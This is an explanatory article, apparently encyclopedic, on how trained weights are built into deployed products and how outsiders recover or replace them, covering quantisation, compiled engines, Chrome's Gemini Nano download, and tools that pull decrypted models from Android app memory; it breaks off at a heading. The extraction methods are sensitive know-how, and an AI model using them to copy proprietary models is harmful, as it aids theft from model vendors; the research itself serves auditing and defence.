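# Extracting and replacing the learned weights of deployed AI models

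## What a deployed model is made of

A deployed machine-learning model is a trained model running in a product, such as a phone app, a car or a web service. Its behaviour depends on its weights (or parameters), the numbers it learned in training. Extracting the model means getting those numbers out of the product in usable form, and replacing it means putting other numbers in their place. The software and hardware around the weights largely determine how hard each task is.

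SkinLearn, a small example, is an Android app that sorts photographs of skin lesions into seven classes, including melanoma. Sutradhar, Biswas and colleagues (2026) describe how they built it in *A Real‐Time Mobile AI‐Assisted System for Skin Disease Prescreening*. They present the work as a feasibility study, and no clinician reviewed the app's answers.

### From camera to result

The phone's camera delivers a stream of frames. App code resizes each frame to 640 × 640 pixels and normalises the pixel values, scaling them to the numerical range used in training. Each pixel has three colour values, so the model receives 1,228,800 numbers, arranged in a block called a tensor.

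The model is stored in its own file, in a format Google designed for phones (.tflite). The file contains the weights and the computation graph, which lists the model's operations, called operators, and how their inputs and outputs connect. Many operators in an image model are convolutions, which slide a small grid of weights across the image and compute a weighted sum at each position.

The runtime is the program that loads the model file and carries out its operators. SkinLearn uses the TensorFlow Lite interpreter, which Google now calls LiteRT. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of AI models on phones, explains that a runtime also reserves memory for the tensors and sends each operator to the main processor, the graphics chip or a neural accelerator, depending on what the phone supports.

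The network outputs another tensor, which contains class numbers and confidence scores. The app turns these into words and draws them over the picture; one screen in the study shows dermatofibroma, a benign growth, at 95% confidence. The list that links class numbers to names is separate from the weights. If someone swaps two names in it, the user can see the wrong disease even if the network computes everything correctly. Google's *Adding metadata to LiteRT models* warns developers that a model will not work well without such companion files.

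Other skin products include more steps around the network. Moleanalyzer Pro computes a malignancy score between 0 and 1 and labels a lesion malignant above 0.5, a cutoff that *Accuracy of a Smartphone-Based Artificial Intelligence Application for Classification of Melanomas* describes as arbitrary. At that cutoff, it caught 95.0% of malignant lesions and correctly cleared 76.7% of the others. A different cutoff would change both figures without changing any weights. SkinVision, a commercial app, checks that a photograph is sharp and centred before passing it to the network. In the study *An artificial intelligence based app for skin cancer detection*, dermatologists then reviewed every picture and could correct the network's output within 48 hours. A copy of SkinVision's network alone would include neither the photograph check nor the dermatologists' review.

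### Six weights

A toy network shows how little the weights amount to alone. It takes two pixel values, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and produces a score; above zero means "suspicious". Between input and score sit two neurons, A and B. Each neuron multiplies the inputs by its own two weights, adds the products and outputs zero if the sum is negative (a rule known as ReLU). The score is a weighted sum of A and B. Stored in a file, the six weights might read:

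2, 2, 1, 2, 1, −2

The graph gives them their meaning:

$$A = \max(0,\ 2x_1 + 2x_2), \quad B = \max(0,\ x_1 + 2x_2), \quad \text{score} = A - 2B$$

Suppose the developers scaled every pixel during training with the formula (pixel − 127.5) / 127.5, which Google gives for the image model MobileNet. Pixel values of 255 and 51 then become 1 and −0.6. A is 0.8, and B is 0 because its sum is negative. The score is therefore 0.8, which counts as suspicious.

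Someone who has only the six numbers cannot work out any of this, because six weights also fit a network with one input and three neurons, or a plain weighted sum of six inputs. Even someone who has the right graph can go wrong in several ways.

| Mistake | Inputs | A | B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, −0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| First four weights in the wrong order (A gets 2 and 1, B gets 2 and 2) | 1, −0.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
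| The two inputs swapped | −0.6, 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 | −2.0 |
| Pixels divided by 255 | 1, 0.2 | 2.4 | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| Raw pixels, no scaling | 255, 51 | 612 | 357 | −102 |

Each of these mistakes changes a lesion's result from suspicious to harmless, even though all six values remain correct and no program crashes or prints an error.

The toy example exaggerates the effect of input errors, because its numbers make every error change the output. Real networks usually lose only part of their accuracy. *ML-EXray* (2021) introduced one input error at a time into working image classifiers and measured the effect. A different resizing method changed accuracy by 1–3%, a wrong normalisation scale lowered it by up to 20%, and rotating the picture by 90 degrees lowered it by 21–39%. Models that locate objects in a picture were less sensitive, and bad normalisation or a wrong colour order lowered their score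 by up to 4%.

These mistakes are easy to make because there is no common convention. *Comparison and Benchmarking of AI Models and Frameworks on Mobile Devices* (2020) found that models differ in their scaling constants and in whether they expect colours in the order red, green, blue or the reverse. *Frustrated with Replicating Claims of a Shared Model?* (2018) describes two further differences, the layout of the tensor (all the red values together, or red, green and blue side by side for each pixel) and whether a program converts bytes to decimals before or after normalising. A person with no other information would probably guess division by 255, which *Beyond the Model* (2023) reports as the typical choice in Android apps, but that guess is wrong for the toy network.

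The model file sometimes contains the scaling constants. Google's format has a place for them, but the developer has to fill it in, and the runtime accepts files without them. If the developer leaves them out, the constants exist only in the app's code.

Quantisation adds another pair of constants, a scale factor and a zero point. It stores numbers at low precision, often as 8-bit integers, and the two constants map those integers back to the original range. In Google's MobileNet example the scale is 0.0078125 and the zero point is 128, so the normalised input −0.6 becomes −0.6 / 0.0078125 + 128 = 51.2, stored as 51, which was the pixel value before normalisation. Normalisation and quantisation nearly cancel in this example, which is presumably why Google tells developers that they can sometimes skip both. A stored weight of 51, however, could represent almost any value until someone finds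 the scale.

### Degrees of separability

A model is separable if someone can take it out of a product and run it, or replace it with another, without rebuilding the rest. The less of the surrounding product they would have to bring along or rebuild, the more separable the model is.

Some model files can be reused with very little else. GGUF is a file format for running language models on ordinary computers. According to Mintlify's *gguf format*, it stores the weights along with the architecture, the number of layers, and the type of tokeniser, the component that cuts text into the units the model reads. A .tflite file with complete metadata is nearly as portable. Without metadata it still runs, but anyone reusing it has to work out the input scaling and the labels from the app.

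Compiled models are harder to separate into parts. A deep-learning compiler turns the graph into machine code for particular hardware, so the compiled program no longer contains a readable list of operators. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables* that reconstructing the whole model requires recovering the operators and their connections, the dimensions of each operator, and the weights.

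The extreme case is Taalas's HC1 chip, which has the weights of the language model Llama 3.1 8B built into its circuitry. It can run only that model, as heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* points out. Bajic's *The path to ubiquitous AI*, the company's own announcement, says that the amount of text the model can take in at once stays adjustable, as do small sets of extra weights, known as low-rank adapters, that modify its behaviour. No software update can replace the model. Replacing it takes a new chip and about two months, according to *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026), a Russian report on AMD's purchase of the company.

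Weights that can't be separated from a chip can still be public, and anyone can download Llama 3.1 8B. The chip's copy is slightly different because Taalas reduced the weights to 3 or 6 bits each, which lowered the model's quality somewhat.

Separability also depends on who is trying to replace the model. The company that runs a hosted model can do so at any time, but its customers cannot.

### Exact weights, equivalent models and approximate copies

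Extraction can succeed to different degrees. The strictest result is a copy of the exact weights, with the same numbers in the same places. A functionally equivalent model gives the same output as the original on every input, but its weights may differ. An approximate copy gives the same output often enough to be useful.

Different weights can give the toy network the same score for every input. Multiplying neuron A's two input weights by 10 and dividing its weight in the score by 10 changes the file to 20, 20, 1, 2, 0.1, −2 without changing any score. Listing neuron B before neuron A in the original file gives 1, 2, 2, 2, −2, 1, which also leaves every score the same. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) uses such changes to show that nobody who sees only inputs and outputs can determine the exact weights of such a network.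 At best, they can recover an equivalent network, one that gives the same output for every input.

An equivalent model is as good as the original for someone who wants to use it, but less useful for someone who wants to establish that a product contains one particular set of weights. Jagielski and colleagues prove that deciding whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard even when both sets of weights are available, so no known method does it efficiently for all networks. In practice, people compare outputs on a sample of inputs.

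Approximate copies need a measure of how close they are to the original, and the result depends heavily on which inputs the model receives. For example, deleting neuron B from the toy network leaves the score for the inputs 1 and −0.6 at 0.8, which is exactly right. For the inputs 1 and 0.2, the network without B gives 2.4, while the original gives −0.4.

Jagielski and colleagues define fidelity as the probability that the copy and the original agree on inputs from a stated distribution. In their experiments, agreement means giving the same label. Task accuracy is the probability that the copy gives the correct answer. The two measures can differ because a faithful copy repeats the original's mistakes, which lowers its accuracy. High fidelity is hard to reach by imitation. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the best copy reached only 93.4%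 fidelity, even though the imitator had all the training data and settings.

Even people who have a deployed model's files may recover only an approximate copy. *NeuroDeX* (2025) presents a tool that works directly on compiled models. For quantised models, the tool is designed to produce functionally very similar versions, using a small amount of training data to estimate the weights.

### Kinds of access

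How much an outsider can recover depends heavily on where the model runs. *Imtidad*, another skin-diagnosis project, offers its service in several forms. The model can run on the user's phone, as a .tflite file, or on a remote server. The diagnosis is the same either way, but the user has the weights only when the model runs on the phone.

Anyone who installs an app has a copy of the files the developer shipped. Recovering a model from those files without running the app is called static extraction. Huang and colleagues rate working from one's own copy as one of the more practical positions for an attacker, because it requires no access to anyone else's device.

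If the developer has encrypted the model, the product generally has to decrypt it before use. Someone who controls the phone can then watch its memory or its calls to the runtime, a method called dynamic extraction. Huang and colleagues consider this practical on one's own device, but much harder on another user's phone or where hardware isolates the model from the rest of the system.

A person who attaches instruments to the circuit board can try to read the memory chips or measure side channels, which leak information through power use, electromagnetic emission, timing or the behaviour of the processor's cache. Some side channels, including the cache, can also be exploited through software alone. Small devices are especially exposed. In *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier survey's finding that microcontrollers lack the computing power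 for the more robust countermeasures.

A user of a hosted model can only send inputs and receive outputs. This is called black-box access, whereas white-box access includes the weights and internals. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual extraction procedure, in which an outsider collects many answers and trains a substitute model to reproduce them, choosing later queries based on earlier ones.

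Huang and colleagues distinguish reachable models from recoverable ones, since a file on one's own phone may still use custom encryption or an unfamiliar format. The routes also reveal different parts of a model. According to Liu and colleagues, side channels mostly expose the graph, while imitating a model through queries generally requires knowing the graph beforehand.

### Who wants the weights

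In most published work, the outsider is a thief. Half of the defence papers that Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed concern the theft of intellectual property. Some outsiders do copy models, and some of them want the copy only to prepare an attack on the original. Outsiders also include auditors, who want to find out what a product's model does and whether it is the one its maker declared, and maintainers, who may need to repair an old model or move it to new hardware, possibly without the original files. Liu and colleagues list reuse, migration and patching among the purposes of their decompiler.

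Anyone copying, auditing or repairing a deployed model needs its weights, its graph, the order of the numbers and their scaling. Encryption or compilation that hides these from a copier also hides them from an auditor or repairer, unless the developer supplies them separately.

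## How trained weights become part of system software

When training ends, the developer has a checkpoint, a saved state from which training could continue. Besides the weights, it usually holds the training algorithm's records, such as running averages of recent changes to each weight. These records don't affect predictions, so developers drop them when they export the model. Several tools then modify the exported model before it reaches a product. Some of their changes destroy information rather than just moving it, and this largely determines how much of the original anyone can recover later.

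In the process Liu and colleagues describe, a training framework such as PyTorch exports the model's computation graph, often in ONNX, an open format for passing models between tools. A deep-learning compiler then simplifies the graph, breaks its operators down into basic linear algebra and produces machine code for a particular processor. Many models on phones are never compiled to machine code, because the developer converts them to a format such as .tflite, which a runtime loads and runs. The order of the steps varies between toolsets.

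| Step | Change | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Export | Weights and graph move to a new format | The training algorithm's records |
| Constant folding | The tool does fixed calculations in advance | The separate numbers that went into them |
| Quantisation | Weights become small integers with scale factors | Finer digits of each weight |
| Operator fusion | Neighbouring operators become one routine | The boundaries between them |
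| Memory-layout change | Weights move to new positions | Nothing |
| Code generation | The graph becomes machine code | The readable list of operators and connections |
| Packaging | The model joins labels, settings and program files | Nothing |
| Signing | The publisher adds a cryptographic check | Nothing |

### Folding batch normalisation

Constant folding computes in advance any part of the graph that does not depend on the input. A common example is batch normalisation, an operator that follows the convolutions in many image networks and keeps values in a steady range. It subtracts a mean μ and divides by √(σ² + ε), where σ² is a variance and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. It then multiplies by γ and adds β, which are both learned. During training, μ and σ² change with each batch of examples. Afterwards they stay fixed, so the operator amounts to one multiplication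 and one addition, and a tool can merge it into the convolution before it.

Take a single weight w and a bias b, which is a learned constant that the convolution adds to its sum. For an input x, the two operators together compute

$$z = \frac{\gamma\,(wx + b - \mu)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}} + \beta$$

Collecting the terms gives z = w′x + b′, with

$$w' = \frac{\gamma w}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}}, \qquad b' = \frac{\gamma\,(b-\mu)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}} + \beta$$

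Suppose γ = 3, √(σ² + ε) = 2, w = 0.5, b = 0.1, μ = 0.3 and β = 0.2. Then w′ = 3 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.75, and b′ = 3 × (0.1 − 0.3) / 2 + 0.2 = −0.1. For an input of 2, the folded operator gives 0.75 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.4, the same as the original pair of operators.

The product now contains 0.75 and −0.1 in place of six numbers, and nobody can recover the six from these two. Halving both γ and the square root, to 1.5 and 1, gives the same result. So does a different set, with γ = 1, a square root of 4, w = 3, b = 0, μ = 0.4 and β = 0. Any values of γ (except zero), the square root, b and μ will work with a suitable w and β.

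A real layer loses less than this example suggests. A convolution filter that covers 3 × 3 pixels in 64 channels has 576 weights, which all share one γ, one β, one μ and one σ². Folding multiplies all 576 by the same factor, so the ratios between them stay the same.

The folded network produces the same outputs as the original, apart from small rounding differences, so the loss mainly affects people who want to resume training under the original conditions or check the product against the developer's checkpoint. However, an auditor who has the checkpoint can easily fold it too and compare the results.

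### Rounding the weights

Quantisation loses information about each weight separately. Suppose a weight is 0.753, the scale is 0.02 and the zero point is 0. The tool divides 0.753 by 0.02 to get 37.65, then rounds it to 38. The runtime reads this back as 38 × 0.02 = 0.76. Every weight between 0.75 and 0.77 becomes 38, so the original weight's position within that range is lost.

The scale is a compromise between range and precision. Signed 8-bit integers run from −128 to 127, so a scale of 0.02 covers weights from −2.56 to 2.54. A wider range would need a larger scale and therefore coarser steps. Rounding causes the largest relative errors in small weights; at this scale, 0.004 becomes zero. Quantisation loses precision but stores each weight in 8 bits instead of the 16 or 32 usual in training. TensorFlow's *Build and convert models*, the documentation for putting models on microcontrollers,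 recommends quantisation to developers who want the smallest possible model.

Folding preserves the network's behaviour, but quantisation changes it, usually slightly. If quantisation rounds a weight from 0.753 to 0.76, someone who extracts 0.76 has the weight the product actually uses, and 0.753 would be a less faithful copy. The rounding is a loss only for someone who wants the developer's original weights.

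Huang and colleagues list two other ways to shrink phone models before packaging: pruning, which removes weights that contribute little, and clustering, which makes many weights share a few values. Neither can be reversed from the shipped file alone.

### Fusion, layout and machine code

Operator fusion does not change the weights' values. If a convolution and a ReLU run separately, the convolution writes all its results to memory and the ReLU reads them back to replace the negative ones with zero. A fused routine makes the replacement as it computes each result, which avoids the extra write and read. The compiled program no longer shows where one operator ends and the next begins, so a person reading it has to work out whether a given routine performs one operator or several.

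The compiled code also depends on the compiler. Liu and colleagues compiled VGG16, an image network whose graph has 41 nodes, with three compilers and compared the routines each produced for the network's first convolution. Facebook's Glow produced a routine with many tangled branches. TVM, which they attribute to Amazon, produced a simpler routine with optimisations on than off. Microsoft's NNFusion produced little more than a jump to a ready-made convolution in a library.

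Changing the memory layout puts values next to each other when the processor needs them at the same time. *NeuroDeX* gives an example from a compiled model, where a tensor with 112 channels of 28 × 28 values is split into 28 groups of 4 channels. Only the order of the values changes.

Compilers regroup weights too. A small convolution with 8 output channels, 4 input channels and 3 × 3 weights for each pair of input and output channels has 288 weights. In the ordinary order, the 36 weights of the first output channel come first, so the second channel's first weight is in position 37. If the compiler groups the output channels in fours and the input channels in twos, and places the output channels innermost, that weight moves to position 2. Anyone who knows the grouping can restore the original order exactly.

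Code generation also removes the readable list of operators. For each operator, the compiler chooses how to arrange the loops and memory accesses, often by searching a very large number of possibilities for a fast one. The finished program contains routines and calls between them, and the weights usually remain as blocks of numbers that the routines take as inputs.

The publisher then packages the model with whatever else the product needs, such as labels or a tokeniser, and signs the package by using a secret key to compute a short code from its contents. A device can check this signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has altered a byte. Signing makes the weights harder to replace on a device that enforces the check, but it does not hinder extraction because it does not hide the contents.

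### Forms of deployment

Developers stop at different points along this route. The table orders the common results from the most separable to the least.

| Form | Taking the model out | Putting another in |
|---|---|---|
| Open model file | Copy the file | Load a different file |
| File in an app package | Unpack the app and copy the file | Rebuild and sign the app again |
| Encrypted file | Obtain the key or a decrypted copy | Encrypt the new model in the way the app expects |
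| Hardware-specific engine file | Copy the file, which needs matching hardware and software | Build a new engine, or refit the weights if the engine allows it |
| Constant array in firmware | Find the array in the firmware | Rebuild and reinstall the firmware |
| Compiled model | Reconstruct the graph and weights from machine code | Compile the new model and link it into the program |
| Weights fixed in silicon | Examine the circuitry | Make a new chip |

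Storing weights in a form that is easy to copy can still make them hard to replace. For example, many developers leave the model file in an app package unencrypted, so anyone can copy it, but changing the file invalidates the app's signature.

TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for running trained models on its graphics chips (GPUs), packages them as binary files called engines. NVIDIA's *How TensorRT Works* explains that a builder tries to find the fastest available routine for each layer on the target GPU and saves the result as a single file, which a runtime loads into the application. In the forum thread *Question regarding Tensorrt engine build vs inference environment*, a user quotes documentation saying that an engine works only on the exact GPU model it was built for. An older NVIDIA guide also required the software versions to match down to the build number, with some exceptions for a safety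 version of the runtime.

These rules have since become less strict. NVIDIA's *Advanced Topics* lists options for engines that work across software versions or across a range of GPUs. NVIDIA also offers weight-stripped engines, which are still closely tied to their hardware but contain the optimised program without the weights. The application adds the weights later, a step NVIDIA calls refitting. NVIDIA says stripping makes the engine file over 95% smaller for image and language models. The builder still needs the weights at the start, because they affect how it optimises the program.

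A microcontroller, the small processor in a sensor or an appliance, often has no file system, so the developer converts the model's .tflite file into a C array of bytes and compiles it into the firmware. In Intel's *AN 1011* (2025), LeNet, a small image network, becomes an array of 660,296 bytes.

Replacing that array normally means rebuilding the firmware, but its bytes are still those of an ordinary model file, including the graph. *Converting a TensorFlow Lite .cc data array into a file on disk* (Warden, 2020) provides a script that turns the source code of such an array back into a file, because developers wanted to open their models in other tools. Someone with only the firmware must first find where the array begins and ends. Extraction from firmware can still be easier than extraction from an engine file, although the table places firmware lower.

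Taalas built the weights into its HC1 chip for speed. Bajic explains that conventional hardware keeps weights in separate memory chips, which are dense and cheap but thousands of times slower to reach than memory on the processor. The HC1 stores the weights and does the arithmetic in the same place.

Taalas reports that the HC1 generates 17,000 tokens (units of text) per second for each user. Memory would otherwise limit this speed. Eight billion weights at 3 bits each take up 3 GB, and a conventional chip generating one token at a time for one user has to read all of them for every token. To match the HC1, it would have to read 51 terabytes per second.

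Bajic says this is nearly ten times faster than the best alternative, and that the chip costs a twentieth as much to build and uses a tenth of the power. These are the company's figures. Taalas ran the speed test on its own chip and on one of the NVIDIA chips in the comparison, and took its figures for three other competitors from Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm. The comparison is not quite like for like, because the HC1's copy of the model is more coarsely quantised. Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, joked that a video of the public demo would look like a screenshot, which supports the claim that the chip is very fast but not the claims about cost or power. heise online reports that the same model also runs on a Raspberry Pi 5, a hobbyist's computer, but very slowly.

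### Gemini Nano in Chrome

Even a model stored in a separate file can be, in practice, part of the program that uses it. In spring 2026 many users of Google's Chrome browser found a file of about 4 GB called weights.bin on their computers, which Chrome had downloaded without asking. It held Gemini Nano, a small language model that Chrome runs locally for features such as scam detection and writing help.

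The most detailed evidence comes from That Privacy Guy's *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device*, in which Alexander Hanff, a computer scientist and lawyer, reconstructed one download from the macOS log of file changes. He had created a new Chrome profile on 23 April for an automated test of websites, and nobody typed or clicked anything in it. The next day Chrome created a folder for the model, unpacked the weights and moved them into place in 14 minutes and 28 seconds. During that time it also unpacked a routine update to its list of revoked security certificates. The weights came with a manifest and a configuration file in a folder with its own version number. Chrome's records showed that it had already run the model once as a check.

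Journalists confirmed parts of this. Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* describes a reporter finding the file on one Mac, deleting its folder and seeing the file return several minutes later. A second Mac and a colleague's laptop did not have it. Sims's *Google Chrome has been silently pushing a 4GB AI model* reports that neither of two older Windows machines qualified for the download. Nobody outside Google seems to know how many computers received it.

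Google told 9to5Google (*Google Chrome takes up 4GB of storage on your computer for AI*, 2026) that it had offered Gemini Nano in Chrome since 2024, that the model uninstalls automatically when a device runs low on resources, and that an off switch had been rolling out since February. Kerns (2026) received the same statement for *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy*. 9to5Google found the switch on a Windows computer but not on a MacBook with the same version of Chrome, and Android Authority reported that many users did not have it.

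In October 2025 a user had already complained to Google's Thomas Steiner that he had turned off the related settings and deleted the model, but it came back. Steiner replied, "There is now way to disable this behavior", presumably meaning "no way" (Steiner and vvanglro hulk, 2025, *How to disable the browser from downloading model files*).

Whether the download was unasked for depends partly on what counts as consent. Android Authority suggests that when users installed Chrome, they probably agreed to let it fetch files it needs. Hanff argues, in his own legal analysis, that European privacy law requires specific consent for storing such a file.

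Google had described much of the mechanism before the controversy. According to its *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025), the download normally starts when a web page or other application first uses one of Chrome's AI functions. In a fresh profile with scam detection active, just checking whether a function is available can start the download. Hanff points to another trigger, a background-download setting that was on in his test profile.

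According to the same documentation, Chrome does not automatically fetch a model again after purging it. This seems to contradict what users saw, but it concerns deletions by Chrome itself, such as when the disk is nearly full. Google's later help page covers manual deletion. *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants* (Kerns, 2026) reported in August that Google now warns that deleting the files manually does not prevent future downloads, whereas turning off the "On-device AI" setting removes the models and prevents Chrome from downloading them again. Chrome also needs about 20 GB of free space before it will download a model that takes up about 4 GB.

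Chrome also controls nearly everything else about the file. It tests the computer's graphics performance and chooses between a larger and a smaller version of Gemini Nano (for example, 4 billion or 2 billion weights). When Google releases an update, Chrome downloads the whole model again and switches to it while the browser is running. Some functions also need low-rank adapters, and every new version of the main model requires new ones. Restoring an older weights.bin could therefore leave a user with adapters that do not fit it.

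Websites that use Gemini Nano have little control over the model. Steiner explained in a discussion with Ellis (Ellis and Steiner, 2025) that Google deliberately prevents a page's scripts from seeing which version is running. A person can look up the version on an internal Chrome page, but a website's developer cannot check it on every visitor's computer. The same site may therefore get different answers on two computers, or on one computer before and after an update.

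Users cannot tell from the file which of Chrome's AI features depend on it. Sims points out that the prominent "AI Mode" in the address bar runs on Google's servers. Thurrott's *Google Clarifies How Chrome's Built-In AI Features Use Local Storage* quotes Google's statement on its support page that some features may keep running after the local models are gone.

### Why developers bind models to software

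Developers of small devices often have to build the model into the program itself. According to TensorFlow, many microcontroller platforms lack a file system, and the easiest way to use a model there is to compile it into the program. In the code of Open Se Cura, an open-source project from Google, developers note that model files on such platforms "must be built into the binary".

Engineers also cite memory as a reason to build weights into the program. GitCode's *Model Conversion and Code Integration* tells microcontroller developers to mark the array that holds the weights as constant, so that it stays in flash, the chip's permanent storage, and does not use up scarce working memory. On larger machines, the need to save space can favour keeping the weights separate. NVIDIA promotes weight-stripped engines as a way to fit more AI functions into an app without making it bigger.

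Speed is another well-documented reason, but mostly for tying the graph to particular hardware. TensorRT can tune an engine to a GPU and still leave the weights out of the finished file, although it uses them during the build. Taalas's chip, however, depends for its speed on having a particular set of weights built into the circuitry.

Liu and colleagues and *NeuroDeX* both note that compilation also reduces dependencies. TVM and Glow can produce a standalone program, with no separate framework to install and update. A TensorRT engine still needs a runtime, and even NVIDIA's lean version takes up about 40 MB.

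The case for a single signed update rests more on inference. A publisher who delivers the model, settings and program through one channel can test them together and prevent mismatches. Chrome works roughly like this. In Hanff's logs, Chrome fetches a control file for the model over an unencrypted connection, with a signature inside the package to protect against tampering. Google's stated aim is to make the process seamless for users and developers. Control over versions was plausibly also a motive, but the published documentation does not establish this.

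Secrecy has the weakest support as a general motive. *NeuroDeX*, a paper on reversing compilation, argues that compiled models are harder to steal than readable files. This is probably true, but it describes a side effect of compilation rather than a motive for it. Some researchers propose generated code as a deliberate defence. Secrecy is an unlikely reason for storing models as firmware arrays, since Warden, who helped build the tool that creates the arrays, also published the script that turns them back into model files.

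## Copying models out of apps and device memory

An Android app comes as a compressed package that anyone can unpack on an ordinary computer. If the developer included the model as a readable file, static extraction mostly means finding that file among the app's pictures, fonts and libraries. Encryption makes this harder because the readable model then exists only while the app is running.

### Recognising a model file

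The easiest way to find an app's model files is by name, but this often fails. In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) manually checked 100 apps that use machine learning and found 24 whose model files followed no clear naming convention. Among the model files they collected from Google Play, 318 had the most common extension, .bin, which programs also use for many other kinds of data, and only 83 ended in .tflite.

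The runtime is another clue. It usually comes as a library of machine code that contains readable text, such as error messages. Sun and colleagues' search tool, ModelXRay, searches this text for words like "tensorflow" and "caffe". Short keywords can cause false matches. In *DeMistify*, Ren, Zuo and colleagues (2024) found that the unrelated name "PatternNode" matched "rnn", the abbreviation for recurrent neural network. They instead trained a classifier on the text in libraries. It correctly classified 98.4% of 304 apps that they had checked by hand, compared with 89.5% for ModelXRay.

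The contents of a model file can also identify it. TensorFlow Lite files usually contain a version mark such as "TFL3", and several other formats include layer names such as "conv1" or "relu". The same strings should help someone find a model array in firmware.

Encryption hides these marks, but it leaves a statistical trace of its own. ModelXRay measures a file's entropy, which describes how evenly the file uses the 256 possible values of a byte:

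$$H = -\sum_{i=0}^{255} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of bytes with the value $i$. A file of identical bytes has an entropy of 0, and a file in which all 256 values are equally common has an entropy of 8. If zeros make up half of a file and the other 255 values share the rest evenly, the entropy is about 5.

Good encryption makes every byte value about equally likely, so encrypted files have an entropy very close to 8. The byte values in trained weights are less evenly distributed. In the usual 32-bit format, one of a weight's four bytes holds its sign and most of its exponent, which sets its rough size. For positive or negative weights between 0.001 and 1 in size, that byte takes only 12 of its 256 possible values. In the study, unencrypted models typically had an entropy between 3.5 and 7.5, and ModelXRay treats a file as encrypted above 7.99. Compressed files can also have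 high entropy, so the tool excludes them by file type.

Sun and colleagues ran ModelXRay on 46,753 Android apps and found 1,468 with models on the device. Of these, 602 (41%) did not encrypt their models. On Google Play, 131 of the 178 apps with models (74%) left them unencrypted, compared with 471 of 1,290 (37%) in two Chinese app stores. One of the Chinese stores supplied over three quarters of all the apps with models, so the overall 41% mostly reflects that store.

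Suppliers probably explain part of the difference. Many Chinese apps used face-recognition software from SenseTime, which sells ready-made models. More than 79% of the apps with SenseTime's framework had encrypted models, compared with around 20% of those using TensorFlow.

### Copying the decrypted model from memory

Dynamic extraction copies a model from memory after the app has decrypted it for the runtime, since the readable version stays there until the app erases or overwrites it.

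Sun and colleagues built a second tool, ModelXtractor, to test how hard this is. It runs an app on the researchers' own phone and adds code that tracks the app's memory use. By default, it copies large blocks of memory just before the app releases them, because by then the model is complete and decrypted. This method captured 12 of the 15 models the researchers describe individually, which means those apps released the memory without erasing the model first.

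The tool then searches the copied blocks for the marks that identify a model file. If the format is unknown, the tool looks for a block of the same size as the encrypted file, since programmers usually reserve that much space for the decrypted version.

Matching by size can mislead. In one loan app, a 1.3 MB block had the right size but was an archive of models that were still encrypted. The developer had encrypted each model, bundled them and encrypted the bundle. The second layer didn't protect the models, because the app had to remove both layers to use them, and ModelXtractor had also captured the fully decrypted copies.

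The tool's success rate depends on which apps one counts.

| Stage | Apps | Share of the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Had encrypted models | 866 | |
| Researchers tested the app | 82 | 9% |
| Researchers got the model to run | 29 | 35% |
| Tool recovered a decrypted model | 18 | 62% |

Sun and colleagues report a 66% success rate, which their abstract applies to protected apps in general. Based on their own counts, the rate is 62% among apps in which the model ran and 22% among all the apps they tested.

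The 53 apps whose models never ran were not necessarily well protected. Some required a regional phone number or a local bank account, and the researchers spent at most two hours on each app. Three of the Google Play apps had no encrypted model.

The 62% figure is rough. Even if the 29 apps had been a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 77%. The researchers instead favoured widely used models and apps that were easy to operate, which may have raised the rate. But they also kept the tool deliberately simple, and a more skilled person would probably have recovered more.

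Recovering one model can affect many products because app makers often buy the same models from the same suppliers. The 18 models also appeared in other apps, 347 in all, or 40% of the apps with encrypted models. One SenseTime model, which checks that a live person is in front of the camera, was in 81 apps.

*All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) concludes that nobody can extract models from memory on a large scale, because getting each app to load its model takes some luck. This difficulty matters less to someone who wants one particular model and will register for the service and spend a few hours on it.

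### Where the key comes from

An app that runs an encrypted model on the phone needs the key to decrypt it. The simplest solution is to ship the key in the app, but an outsider who finds it there can decrypt the model too. Nayan and colleagues cite this as a known weakness of encrypted model files.

Sun and colleagues found that some commercial model software checks a licence before it decrypts the model, and that developers shipped the licence unprotected in the same package. Anyone who copies the software and its licence can use the software without breaking the encryption. They also found 60 cases in which different companies used the same licence, including one shared by 12 companies. This suggests unauthorised use but doesn't prove it. Copying a licence could save a company money, since one supplier, Face++, charged between $50,000 and $200,000 a year for a licence that worked offline.

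The researchers contacted 12 large vendors whose models they had found exposed, and five replied. Two of those five had no practical way to protect their models, and one of the two was waiting for suitable hardware.

Apple's Core ML, the runtime built into iPhones, delivers a model's decryption key separately from the app. Pastuszak (2026), a security consultant, explains in *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc* that Apple's development software encrypts the model while building the app and uploads the key to Apple's server. The phone downloads the key when the user first opens the app, so someone who unpacks the app gets the encrypted model without the key. FairPlay, Apple's copy-protection system, handles the download and the decryption, and Apple has made FairPlay's code very hard to analyse.

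Pastuszak could not obtain the key, but he took control of the running app and changed the model's predictions by giving it his own inputs. This effectively gave him black-box access to the model on his own phone, without the query limits that a hosted service might impose. His test did not settle whether someone could also read the decrypted weights from memory.

Protecting a model in an iPhone app is of little use if an attacker can read the same weights from the Android version. In *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2023) compared iPhone apps with their Android versions and found 62 models that had the same structure and weights on both systems, but were in Core ML format on the iPhone and TensorFlow Lite format on Android.

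### Running the model through its own app

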